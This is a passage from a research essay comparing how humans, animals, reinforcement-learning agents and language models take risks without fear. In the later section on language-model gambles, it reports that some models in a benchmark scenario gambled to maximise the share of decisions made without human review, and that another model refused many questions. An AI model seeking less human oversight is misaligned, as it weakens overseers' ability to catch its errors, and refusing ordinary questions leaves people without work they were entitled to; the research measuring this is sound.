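In the 1994 study, 44 healthy volunteers gradually moved to the good decks, while six patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring the bad ones. In 1996 the Iowa group measured sweating in seven patients and 12 healthy people. After some experience, the healthy players sweated more before drawing from a bad deck. The patients did not, although they still reacted after wins and losses. Damasio's explanation, the somatic marker hypothesis, is that bodily reactions learned from past outcomes steer people away from bad options before they reason their way to a decision.

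A third study, in 1997, bears most directly on AI agents that have read about danger without experiencing it. The experimenters stopped ten healthy players and six patients every ten cards to ask what they understood about the game. The healthy players started to favour the good decks before they could say why. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad and still played badly. If a result from so few patients is reliable, knowing about a danger is not always enough to make someone avoid it.

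Critics have mostly disputed the role of bodily signals. Dunn and colleagues argue that players can work out the payoffs more easily than the Iowa group assumed, that the sweating can be interpreted in several ways, and that there is little evidence that feedback from the body causes good choices. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, repeated the questioning and the skin measurements. The players did well, but their sweating did not differ between good and bad decks at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* describes a game whose odds shifted over time, and several tests again failed to support the hypothesis.

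Another criticism is that, because of the order of the cards, players first learn that deck B is excellent and must then unlearn it. In the original layout, described in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, the first penalty in deck B comes on the ninth card. In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, Fellows and Farah (2005) found that a general difficulty with this kind of reversal seemed to explain most of the poor performance of patients with ventromedial damage. They also found that damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is higher up and to the side, impaired performance on the task. Shiv and colleagues' seven comparison patients had damage in this region but had done well on the Iowa task.

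The evidence supports the basic result better than its explanation. *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task* (Moore, Naragon-Gainey and colleagues, 2025) combined 25 studies covering 994 people with brain injuries and 1,194 controls. The injured people scored 0.57 standard deviations lower on average (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.82). But their injuries were of many kinds, including strokes and blows to the head, and results varied widely between studies, so the average measures the effect of brain injury in general more than the effect of missing fear. Healthy people's scores are also only weakly to moderately stable from one test to the next.

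### When a loss is a warning

Moore and colleagues found almost no difference between the groups on the first 20 cards (0.01 standard deviations), and the gap opened only afterwards. In the investment game, too, players begin alike and diverge as losses arrive. So in both games, the patients may differ mainly because losses change their behaviour less, rather than because they start with a greater appetite for risk. This can't be the full explanation, since De Martino's two patients had no loss aversion to begin with.

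Responding weakly to losses helps in the investment game and hurts in the Iowa task. In the investment game, the bet is good and a lost coin toss carries no information about the next one, so fear only costs money. In the Iowa task, the penalties are the only sign that a deck is bad, and a player who responds weakly to them keeps losing. Shiv and colleagues also point out that their players knew the odds, while the Iowa players did not. The researchers couldn't say whether the brain handles known and unknown odds through different processes.

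Shiv and colleagues retell an anecdote from Damasio that shows how fear can get in the way outside the laboratory. A patient with ventromedial damage came to an icy patch of road where other drivers had braked in panic and skidded. The patient remembered not to brake, felt no panic, and drove across safely. Fear would have been a hindrance because the patient already knew what to do.

These patients tend to do badly in daily life, where the odds usually aren't known. Dunn and colleagues describe the patient EVR, who reasoned normally or better on many laboratory tests after a brain tumour but could not plan ahead and tended to choose unsuitable friends and business partners. Shiv told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that people with this sort of damage typically lose their jobs and friends.

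The laboratory stakes were also tiny, since nobody in the investment game could lose more than the $20 they had just received. If each investment had also carried a hidden 1% chance of costing the player $100, investing would have lost about 75 cents a round on average instead of gaining 25 cents. Yet a player who invested in all 20 rounds would have had an 82% chance of avoiding the $100 loss, and would probably have looked wiser than the nervous players. Running such an experiment with ruinous losses would be unethical, so we cannot learn directly from the lesion studies how fearless people behave when one mistake is irreversible.

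### Injury without pain

Doctors have recorded much more serious harm in people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a group of rare genetic conditions. The child in the case report *Conservative Treatment or Surgical Treatment* (Yu, Tu and colleagues, 2020) had five painless leg fractures in two years. A boy in *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* had apparently painless burns on his face, neck and body at 15 months, and later fractured his skull several times by hitting his head. A three-year-old in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain without Anhidrosis* injured a toe while playing and never complained. The toe became infected, and surgeons eventually had to amputate it.

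Some of the injuries among people who cannot feel pain are what one would expect from recklessness. A child who feels nothing when biting a finger has no immediate reason to stop. *Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis*, a report on a nine-year-old girl and her younger brother, attributes many such patients' wounds to curiosity. In *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Anhidrosis With Orthopedic and Self‐Injury Complications*, Amin, Saeed and colleagues (2024) describe a five-year-old boy who had injured himself and had also broken a thigh bone.

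Pain also alerts people to an injury and makes them rest while it heals. *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children*, a review of ten children treated in Paris, six of them with congenital insensitivity to pain, notes that the injuries typically follow minor knocks and go unrecognised. A child who cannot feel pain may break an ankle without taking any unusual risk, and the worst harm comes from continuing to walk on it.

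These children have as much stake in their own bodies as any other child, but they lack the signal that they are being harmed. A stake alone therefore doesn't produce care, because the decision-maker also needs some way to detect harm in time. This weakens the argument that AI agents will be reckless simply because they have nothing to lose. An agent with good information about the damage it is doing might be better placed to avoid it than a person who has a stake but no such information. An agent that gets no feedback when it breaks something can, like these children, keep doing damage without noticing.

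The clinical reports are limited evidence about how people choose risks. Doctors write up striking cases, nearly all of these patients were children, and nobody tested their choices on a series of measured risks. Some forms of the condition also affect sweating and temperature control, and one of the boys had poor attention, so these patients differed from other people in more than their response to pain.

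### Tired people

Fatigue is a human weakness that AI agents lack, at least in its biological form. A review cited in *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* found a link between sleep loss and risky decisions in 25 of 32 studies. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a newer review of 25 articles published in 2025, found mixed results.

Some experiments do find that sleep loss increases risk-taking. In *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept 37 male students awake for 36 hours and found that they shifted towards riskier bets in a dice game. *Effects of Total and Partial Sleep Deprivation on Reflection Impulsivity and Risk-Taking* (2020) reports, oddly, that a group of 42 people took more risk after partial sleep loss, but a separate group of 32 did not after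 a night without sleep.

Other studies find that sleep loss has no effect on risk-taking, or reduces it. Several used a game in which each pump of a virtual balloon adds money and a burst loses it. In one study of 56 people in the 2025 review, a sleepless night did not change how much risk people took in this game, although brain regions that process wins and losses responded less. *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol* describes 23 young adults who, after sleep deprivation, pumped and burst about as many balloons as when rested but responded in half the time. In *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making*, people took less risk in pursuit of gains after 29.5 hours awake.

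*Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback* found no difference in gambling after two nights of short sleep, which is closer to what a guide or surgeon might go through in an ordinary week. According to its conclusion, publication bias probably affects this young field, because journals are more likely to print positive results. That bias could be one explanation for the high count in the earlier review.

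The evidence that tiredness makes it harder to stop is stronger. *A meta analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation* (2024) combined 24 studies of 712 healthy people and found a moderate decline in inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response, such as pressing a button, when signalled not to respond. Tired people may also respond less to losses. Xu and colleagues' students still made good use of wins but poorer use of losses. In *Sleep deprivation elevates expectation of gains and attenuates response to losses* (2007), a brain-imaging experiment with 26 people, a day without sleep weakened the brain's response to losing. These findings are at least loosely similar to the behaviour of the lesion patients who carried on after losing.

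Fatigue probably makes an expert dangerous mainly by causing slips and missed warnings, and less by making them more willing to take risks. An agent that doesn't tire would avoid those slips, but would not necessarily be more willing to give up a success for safety.

### People who like danger

The psychologist Marvin Zuckerman defined sensation seeking as the need for varied, novel and complex experiences and the willingness to take physical and social risks to get them. People who score high on it take more risks, but the strength of the link depends heavily on the kind of risk. *Testing Risk-Taking Behavior in Chinese Undergraduate Students* gives these correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

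| Kind of risk | Correlation with sensation seeking |
|---|---|
| All kinds together | 0.51 |
| Recreation | 0.61 |
| Health and safety | 0.31 |
| Social | 0.30 |
| Gambling | 0.24 |
| Ethical | 0.24 |
| Investment | 0.16 |

Sensation seeking shares 37% of its variation between people with recreational risk-taking, but less than 3% with investment risk-taking (these figures are the squared correlations). The recreation figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the definition of sensation seeking includes a willingness to take physical risks. All the answers came from questionnaires filled in by students in one country, and a correlation cannot show that the love of thrills causes the risk-taking.

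Sensation seeking is linked to positive risks as well as harmful ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, *Positive and Negative Risk-Taking in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* measured harmful risks, such as falsifying a test result or catching the virus on purpose, and risks the researchers classed as positive. Young people one standard deviation higher in sensation seeking scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on harmful risks and 0.18 higher on positive ones.

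Sensation-seeking also varies between groups of people. *Sex differences in sensation-seeking*, a meta-analysis with 7,425 men and 9,511 women in its main comparison, found that men scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on average. A profession's record of risk-taking may therefore partly reflect who chooses to join it. For example, climbing presumably attracts more thrill-seekers than accountancy.

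A taste for danger could matter a good deal for mountain guides. But the work of most AI agents is more like investing or following rules than climbing, and in those areas the link between sensation seeking and risk-taking is weak. If these correlations are a fair guide, an AI agent doing office work has only a small advantage over a human in the same job because it gets no thrill from danger.

### Losing fear and never having had it

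Most of the patients in the investment game had lost some of their capacity for emotion to a stroke, a tumour operation or an infection. Their average age at the time of the study was in the fifties. Many had presumably learned to drive, handle money and deal with other people before the damage, and they kept what they had learned, as the driver on the ice did. They also still wanted the gift certificate. A person who loses some emotional capacity in this way keeps most of their other reasons to be careful.

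The few people who never had these emotions are a closer comparison with an AI agent than people who lost them as adults. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months. They had normal basic cognitive abilities but severely impaired social behaviour and little sensitivity to the future consequences of their actions, as people injured in adulthood do. They were also poor at social and moral reasoning, unlike people injured in adulthood. This suggests that emotions help children to learn social and moral rules, and that someone who loses those emotions later can still rely to some extent on what they learned.

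Talmi and colleagues studied two patients whose amygdala had degenerated from birth, with more reassuring results. The patients gambled more than other people but still showed the usual susceptibility to framing, so some normal habits of choice can apparently develop without a working amygdala. Each study had only two patients, and the studies involved damage to different parts of the brain, so it would be rash to say which is the better guide.

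A language model differs from both groups. The human brain evolved to use fear to rule out dangerous options quickly, and it still relies on fear after an injury has impaired it. A model never relied on fear in this way, so its training may have produced some other means of ruling out dangerous options, or none. Like the people injured as adults, it has a large store of knowledge built up by people who felt fear, but like the people injured as infants, it has never learned from fears of its own. The lesion studies don't show which resemblance matters more, but they do suggest that it would be useful to measure how far an agent changes course after a loss or a warning. Researchers can do this without settling whether the agent feels anything.

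## Animals, pilots and learning machines in the same task

Brain injuries change many things about a person at once. Researchers can make a more direct comparison by giving a trained agent and a living creature the same task and recording what each does. They have done this with mice evading a robot, a fighter pilot in simulated combat and racing drones. In most of these contests the mouse or person was in little real danger, so any caution they showed must have come partly from something other than the danger.

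### Mice and a robot predator

Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, compared eight mice with simulated agents. To reach water, the thirsty mice had to cross a hexagonal arena scattered with obstacles while a robot hunted them. The robot drove towards any mouse in view and otherwise searched hidden spots at random. When it got within 27.5 centimetres of a mouse, it "captured" the mouse by firing a blast of air at it.

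The agents moved through a simulated copy of the arena and, like the mice, could see the robot only when nothing blocked the view. They scored +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being caught. Han and colleagues made the reward and penalty equal in size because they considered both the water and the air blast fairly mild for a mouse. Their main agent used TDMPC-2, a reinforcement learning method that learns to predict the results of its actions and plans a few steps ahead.

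| Measure | Mice | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without capture | 86% | about 80% |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
| Crossings mostly along the wall | about 70% | 0% |
| Crossings that began with a wait | 27.7% | 0% |
| Average length of a crossing | 14.04 steps (3.5 seconds) | 7.09 steps (1.8 seconds) |

The agent and the mice had similar success rates, but the agent ran almost straight to the goal. The places it visited overlapped only 20.9% with those the mice visited. It also typically needed several air blasts before it learned to avoid the robot, while a mouse kept away after one. Han and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked a self-preservation instinct and readily risked "death" for small gains in efficiency.

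Some of these differences are weak evidence about caution. *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity*, by Lai, Espinosa and colleagues, describes the same arena and task. When the researchers removed the robot, the mice went back to running along the walls, so wall-following is at least partly a habit mice have without a threat. The waiting is better evidence, because mice paused near the entrance 2.8 times per crossing while the robot was there and 1.2 times after it was gone.

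### What a capture cost

Perhaps the agents had no need of an instinct and were solving their task correctly, since a capture cost them only 1 point. The scoring rule makes this less convincing than it sounds. If a capture costs C points:

average score = chance of reaching the goal − C × chance of capture

If every crossing ends in either the goal or a capture, the safest way of crossing has the highest average score, however small C is. With C at 1, the mice's record would score 0.72 (0.86 − 0.14) and the agents' about 0.60. Speed mattered very little because the training discounted later rewards by only 0.5% per step. Seven extra steps would lower the score by about 3.5%, and one fewer capture per hundred crossings would make up for that.

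An agent that maximised this reward perfectly should therefore have waited too, if waiting helps as much in the simulator as it seems to in the arena. It may help less, because the mice ran from a physical robot and the agents from a simulated one. Agents trained with two other learning methods also ended up crossing without waiting after enough training, which suggests that rushing may be close to the best policy in the simulator. Counting how often the simulated robot catches a cautious agent and a bold one could settle this.

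In an earlier experiment, reported in *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022), the physical robot chased two live mice and then a computer-controlled prey that moved at the mice's average speed. The mice escaped capture in 86% of 230 crossings, and the program did about as well in 100 crossings. The program had no fear and no memory of earlier crossings, but it did have the location of every obstacle and the rule the robot followed. It used its limited planning time to examine only routes between places where planning was likely to help. A standard planning program without this shortcut did worse. Matching the mice thus seems to require good information and efficient planning, but not an instinct for self-preservation.

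The mice weren't facing death either. When Lai and colleagues turned off the air blasts, some mice climbed onto the moving robot and stayed there, so their fear of it came from the blasts. Lai and colleagues argue that the mice can't know the robot isn't lethal, because they rarely stay within its reach. But the mice averaged 27 crossings per half-hour session with the robot present. At a capture rate of 14%, they were caught nearly four times per session and survived every time. Their caution looks excessive for this robot and better suited to the predators that mice evolved with.

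### Teaching an agent to hesitate

Han and colleagues then made two changes to the training. The agent learns partly by replaying stored experiences, and the first change multiplied the penalty for bad ones by 200 during replay. The agent tried more routes and kept closer to the walls, but it still didn't wait at the entrance. This is a little surprising, because with C at 200, a crossing is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 99.5%, so an agent that could wait in safety should have done so. The robot's search may explain why it didn't, since no hiding place stays safe for long.

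The second change lowered the value of uncertain positions:

learning target = reward + γ × (value of the next position − α × variance of the values of possible moves there)

Here γ is the discount factor, 0.995, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When the robot is near, some moves are much better than others, so the variance rises sharply and the position loses value. The agent therefore learns to avoid positions where the choice of move matters a great deal. Han and colleagues had first tried an existing method that penalises surprise everywhere, but it produced no waiting.

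With both changes, the agent's overlap with the mice rose from 20.9% to 86.1%, though overlap measures only whether they visited the same places, not how often. The agent waited at the start of 32.4% of crossings and took 13.89 steps on average, nearly the same as a mouse. These figures show the method at its best, because Han and colleagues selected the best-performing version of each agent and pooled data from two altered agents with different values of α. They found that cautious behaviour emerged only under particular settings, and they call the method a proof of concept.

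The result shows that a designer can make an agent hesitate by changing the calculations used in training. It is less informative about whether the hesitation was useful. An agent can copy a careful animal's pauses without becoming safer, and Han and colleagues judged the altered agent by its resemblance to a mouse and did not report its capture rate.

Han and colleagues also put the language model ChatGPT-4 in the mouse's place. At each step it received a picture of the arena and a text description, and it replied with a move and a one-line explanation. Like the trained agents, it entered the arena without waiting, while writing comments such as "Moving cautiously towards the goal while avoiding obstacles". It took evasive action once the robot came into view. Han and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of the world may lack something related to anxiety and fear.

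The instructions may have contributed to the mismatch between the model's words and its moves. They included a sample reply that paired a move towards the goal with a comment about keeping a distance from the predator, and the model's comments closely resemble that one. They also required exactly one small step each time, with no mention of waiting, whereas the trained agents had a separate signal for staying put. Han and colleagues ran fewer trials with this model because of the cost, and it is now several generations old.

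### The instructor and the algorithm

In August 2020 an AI agent called Falco beat an F-16 instructor pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. The match ended the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which the US defence research agency DARPA tested whether AI agents could learn close air combat. Heron Systems, a small company, had trained Falco by reinforcement learning in billions of simulated fights against a league of 102 other agents. The pilot, known only by the call sign Banger, had flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours.

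Falco usually turned straight towards its opponent, fired from almost head-on and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Training rules forbid US pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to fire guns at an angle of more than 135 degrees, where 180 degrees is head-on. The Center's explanation was that self-preservation instincts did not constrain the AI, and Han and colleagues later explained their agents' behaviour in the same way.

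Banger explained his own side differently in Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the match. He says that following the training rules builds habits into human pilots, so he might not be comfortable flying where he could hit something or taking a nearly head-on shot, and the AI would exploit that. He was in a chair wearing a virtual-reality headset, so a collision could not have hurt him. He had carried his habits from the aircraft into a setting where they were of no use, much as the mice had carried their caution into the arena.

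This is good evidence that an expert's caution comes partly from training, not only from fear of death, but it is one man's account of a heavy defeat. The officer in charge of the programme said both aircraft routinely broke the two limits, so Banger's habits can't have held him back completely. Fear may also have helped form those habits, since the rules exist to prevent fatal collisions. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' own account, attributes the result mostly to Falco's accurate shooting.

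The set-up partly explains Falco's accuracy. Falco had perfect information about the position and movement of both aircraft, which no pilot has in a real fight. Neither side had to fire a gun, because an aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone 3,000 feet long. One simplification helped Banger by removing the physical strain of hard turns. The most important omission for the question of caution was the protective "bubble" that the 500-foot rule puts around each aircraft, so Falco could pass at 100 feet without penalty.

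Falco was much more careful about the ground. In earlier rounds, Heron's agents had dropped below the minimum altitude in almost half of defensive situations, and the company worked to eliminate this before the final. In the fifth fight, Banger descended to the minimum altitude, apparently hoping to exploit the old weakness, but Falco did not go below it. Falco had no instinct for self-preservation, but it had learned to stay within the one safety limit that its developers worked on. It did not follow the limits that the simulation left out. This fits the view that an agent's caution depends largely on its training.

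### Safety rules in a real aircraft

Next, AI agents flew a real jet, the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced that in 2023 the aircraft had flown the first air combat tests between an AI and a human-piloted F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the team added them before the live flights. The live tests began with defensive flying and built up to nose-to-nose engagements, often within 2,000 feet of the human opponent.

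Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI at any time. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, they never had to do so during the dogfights. DARPA says in a video cited by Breaking Defense (2024) that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

All of this comes from the people who ran the programme, whose aim was to persuade pilots to trust such systems. The results of the fights are classified, so outsiders can't tell how much the safety rules reduced success in combat. Safety also depended on engineers, who changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Even so, the flights are a useful counterpart to Falco's. Agents trained in simulation kept to limits on a real aircraft without having to be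 made afraid of crashing, once engineers had built those limits in.

### Racing for position

Penalties for collisions also matter in video-game racing. Gran Turismo Sophy, which Sony AI presented in 2022, learned by reinforcement learning to beat some of the world's best Gran Turismo players. A driver can gain places by shoving other cars off the track, so Sony's researchers deducted points for collisions, with a separate deduction for running into the car in front. The human players couldn't get hurt either, and their clean driving also depended on the rules of the sport.

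Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) soon achieved comparable results with physical vehicles. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, they raced an autonomous drone called Swift against three human champions. The pilots steered from beside the track, using headsets that showed the view from their drones, so a crash could lose them a race but not injure them. Swift's training rewarded progress towards the next gate and deducted 5 points for hitting a gate or the ground, which also ended the run. Swift won 15 of 25 races. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent and four a collision with a gate. In the other two, it was slower.

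Kaufmann and colleagues say that human pilots can slow down when they have a clear lead, to reduce the risk of a crash. Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected finish. They point out that it may therefore have risked too much when leading and too little when trailing. This follows from Swift's design, but the evidence that human pilots adjust their pace is weaker. Their lap times varied more than Swift's, which fits deliberate pacing but could also come from uneven flying.

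Adjusting risk in this way makes sense for anyone who only wants to win. As an invented example, suppose the leader wins 90% of the time at an easy pace and 80% at full speed, while the pilot behind wins 5% of the time flying normally and 20% flying wildly. The leader should ease off and the pilot behind should fly wildly, even if that usually ends in a crash. Fear of injury plays no part in either choice. The pilot behind is in much the same position as the agent that Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe, which has a small budget and little time left.

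Later races give some direct support for the idea that people take more risks when behind. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes races between autonomous drones and Marvin Schaepper, one of the three champions who had raced Swift. Schaepper was usually behind and tried increasingly aggressive manoeuvres to catch up, often hitting a gate or losing control. The drones had trained against other drones, and their collision avoidance did not depend on the state of the race. None collided with Schaepper when he flew against three of them at once, and the one-on-one races had a single mid-air contact.

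One pilot's races can't establish how people in general behave, and another champion seems to have done well by being patient. In April 2025, an autonomous drone beat a leading human pilot in Abu Dhabi, a result that Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, regard as an overlooked milestone. At the next championship, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim narrowly won a best-of-nine final against an AI drone. According to Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, Kim waited for the drone to make a mistake and took the lead when it did.

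An agent's indifference to its place in the race also comes from how its developers train it. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) describes drones whose training rewarded them only for finishing a lap before an opponent they could observe. The drones learned to fly fast and use racing tactics without any separate reward for speed. A drone trained this way has the same incentive as a human pilot to gamble when it is losing. A designer who wants it to stay careful when it is behind has to penalize crashing more than losing.

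## How language models choose between gambles

Unlike Falco and Swift, which learned how much risk to take from rewards alone, a language model is first trained on human writing, in which people regret bets, chase losses and advise each other to play safe. If models learn people's attitudes to risk along with their language, findings about human experts could apply to AI agents even though the agents have nothing at stake. Researchers have tested this by offering models the same sorts of bets psychologists offer people.

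### One gamble under prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between gambles. In their account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now. Each further pound gained or lost matters a little less than the one before, and most people are also loss-averse. A common version of the value function is:

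value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −λ × x^0.88

λ measures loss aversion, as it did in the studies of brain damage. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) gives two estimates of λ for people, 2.25 from the classic work and 1.96 from a recent meta-analysis.

Suppose a coin toss wins £12 or loses £6. It is worth £3 on average, but someone with λ at 2.25 gives it a negative value:

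½ × 8.91 − ½ × 2.25 × 4.84 = −0.99

That person turns it down, as does anyone with λ above 1.84. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which this example ignores.)

The curve also predicts that people prefer a sure £6 to a coin toss for £12 or nothing, because the value of £6 on the curve (4.84) is more than half the value of £12 (8.91). With losses the signs reverse, so the same people would rather toss a coin between losing £12 and losing nothing than take a sure loss of £6. Someone can therefore switch from caution to gambling when the same choice is described in terms of losses, which psychologists call a framing effect.

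### Human habits or plain arithmetic

Language models show little loss aversion in simple bets. Marks and Vollberg offered nine models coin tosses with stakes between 20 pence and £12, and estimated values of λ from 0.88 to 1.59. Any model with λ in that range would accept the £12 toss if its value curve were otherwise like a person's. Most of the models usually took the option worth more on average, and preferred the sure amount when the two were equal.

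Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each win or loss would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When the models rated one amount at a time, eight of the nine gave stronger ratings to gains than to equal losses, which is the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash put wins of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale and losses of the same size only about halfway from zero to the bottom. A tenth model, which had only been pretrained, showed the same pattern, so post-training is probably not its only source. The ratings are text about feelings, not evidence that a model has any. A formula built from a model's own ratings did not reliably explain its choices better than one based on money.

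Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, found more human-like behaviour by presenting the bets as stories. Five models chose between a safe, a moderate and a high-risk option, all with the same average payoff. In a sports story, the models made the safe choice 89% of the time when the team had a chance to take the lead, and the riskiest choice 86% of the time when it was facing defeat. In a maritime crisis, they chose to negotiate 55% of the time when the story emphasised gains and 24% when it emphasised losses. The pattern reversed in a story about changing careers, where the models made the safe choice more often under threat (87%) than under opportunity (42%). In a story about a business merger, the framing had hardly any effect.

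The sports result is less striking than it looks because, in the losing version, the team was 15 points behind with two minutes left. Safe play meant certain defeat, so a coach who only wants to win should gamble, for the same reason as a drone pilot who is behind. The reversal in the career story is also hard to explain with one general bias. But when Payne removed the stories and gave two of the models only the numbers, the framing effects vanished, which supports his view that the bias comes from the language of the scenario. If he is right, an agent might take more risk on a job described as a rescue than on the same job described as routine maintenance.

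A model's choices also depend on what else it has learned. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people the same small set of bets and compared their answers with those of an imaginary player who always chooses the option with the highest average payoff. The models fell into two groups. Among the leading models, those built for step-by-step reasoning gave answers that correlated with the imaginary player's at 0.86 or more, while the correlation for conversational models was below 0.5. Comparisons between versions of the same model, such as the general and mathematical versions of Qwen2.5, indicate that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference.

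Neither group of models chose much like people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human answers most closely, with a correlation of 0.42. The conversational models' choices also shifted more than people's did when Ge and colleagues changed the order of the options or described gains as losses. The correlations are low partly because of the bets chosen, which seem to have been ones where people stray furthest from the average, but they are still evidence against the idea that a model trained on human text will gamble like a typical human.

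### The drift towards neutrality

Newer models choose more closely in line with expected value. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure amount and a coin toss for 20 tokens or nothing, and varied the sure amount to find where each model stopped gambling. GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6 tokens, giving up almost a quarter of the toss's average value of 10 tokens to avoid the risk. GPT-5.6 switched at about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral when the offers rise in whole tokens.

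Older models could usually work out the average too, but they more often chose against it because of the story. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other models classify the written explanations. Among answers that picked the option with the higher average, the share whose explanations never discussed the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

A risk-neutral agent is not necessarily reckless, provided it counts harm to others in full. The danger is that it counts only the amounts stated in the gamble. In one scenario, the model played an AI system choosing how many of every 100 decisions it could make without human review. The risky option was a coin toss between 80 and 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol both treated autonomy as a quantity to maximise and took the toss over a sure 34. Claude Opus 5 preferred even a sure 14 to the toss, and explained that oversight catches errors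 the model may not be able to detect itself.

Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 realistic scenarios, so greater capability does not inevitably produce risk neutrality. Its answers also varied more than those of the other three leading models when questions were reworded. The paper's text calls it the most stable, but the paper's figures measure variation and are highest for Opus 5. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the comparison. It refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first, which looks more like a reaction to wording than caution.

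Newer models still show some human-like patterns. As the average value of a bet rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8% of that value for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up 10% to 24%. Five of nine models were also more cautious when the tokens belonged to a person than when they belonged to the model. Kimi K3, for example, stopped gambling at 7.8 tokens for a person and 9.6 for itself. If caution came only from having a personal stake, we would expect the models to be more cautious with their own tokens. But the tokens were imaginary, and the other four models showed no clear difference between the two cases.

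### More cautious than people, or less?

Studies from 2025 that compared models directly with people found different results, sometimes for different models in the same experiment. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a game with ten red and blue boxes, one of which hides a coin. The player sees how many boxes there are of each colour and bets on the colour of the box with the coin. People bet about a quarter of their money when the split was close to even, and more as the odds improved. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini bet around 90% whatever the odds, while Gemini 1.5 Pro typically bet less than 30%.

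People played more flexibly, but o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest. The more common colour always has a better than even chance, so large bets raise the score on average. In a game where one loss ended everything, betting 90% each time would soon be disastrous.

Li and colleagues also gave the models the Iowa gambling task, a card game that patients with ventromedial damage play badly. They reworded it and changed the payoffs so that the models couldn't recall the answer. All five models beat the human players, and four had higher fitted loss aversion than people did. This seems to contradict Marks and Vollberg, but losses in the Iowa task are informative, so the models may have learned quickly from them without being averse to them. If so, a language model can respond to warnings without bodily signals, at least when the warnings are numbers given after every move.

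In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, sex, education, income and city of real survey respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and asked the models to choose lotteries as those people would. Both models chose more cautiously than the respondents had, and their answers were less accurate when the prompts were in Chinese. The experiment measures how the models simulate other people's choices rather than their own willingness to gamble. The instructions also told the models to weigh expected income against potential risks, which may have made them more cautious.

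A more active task gave a similar result for one model. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), copies of Llama 3.3 70B foraged in places with different levels of threat from predators, a task loosely similar to the mouse experiment. They consistently chose safer places than people did. Their risk preferences also varied only about half as much as people's, which increases the risk that many copies will make the same mistake.

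Prompts can greatly change how much risk a model takes. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) reports that models set similar prices in auctions whether they were given no special instructions or told to be risk-averse. In *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), models tended to bid too little in a sealed-bid auction, but telling Claude to seek risk made it bid far too much. A model's default attitude to risk may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will act when its user has written "move fast" in the instructions.

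Models rank in a fairly steady order of boldness across tasks when researchers keep their method fixed. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, five of the six models each kept almost the same rank whether they were flying a drone, sorting patients by urgency or investing money. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

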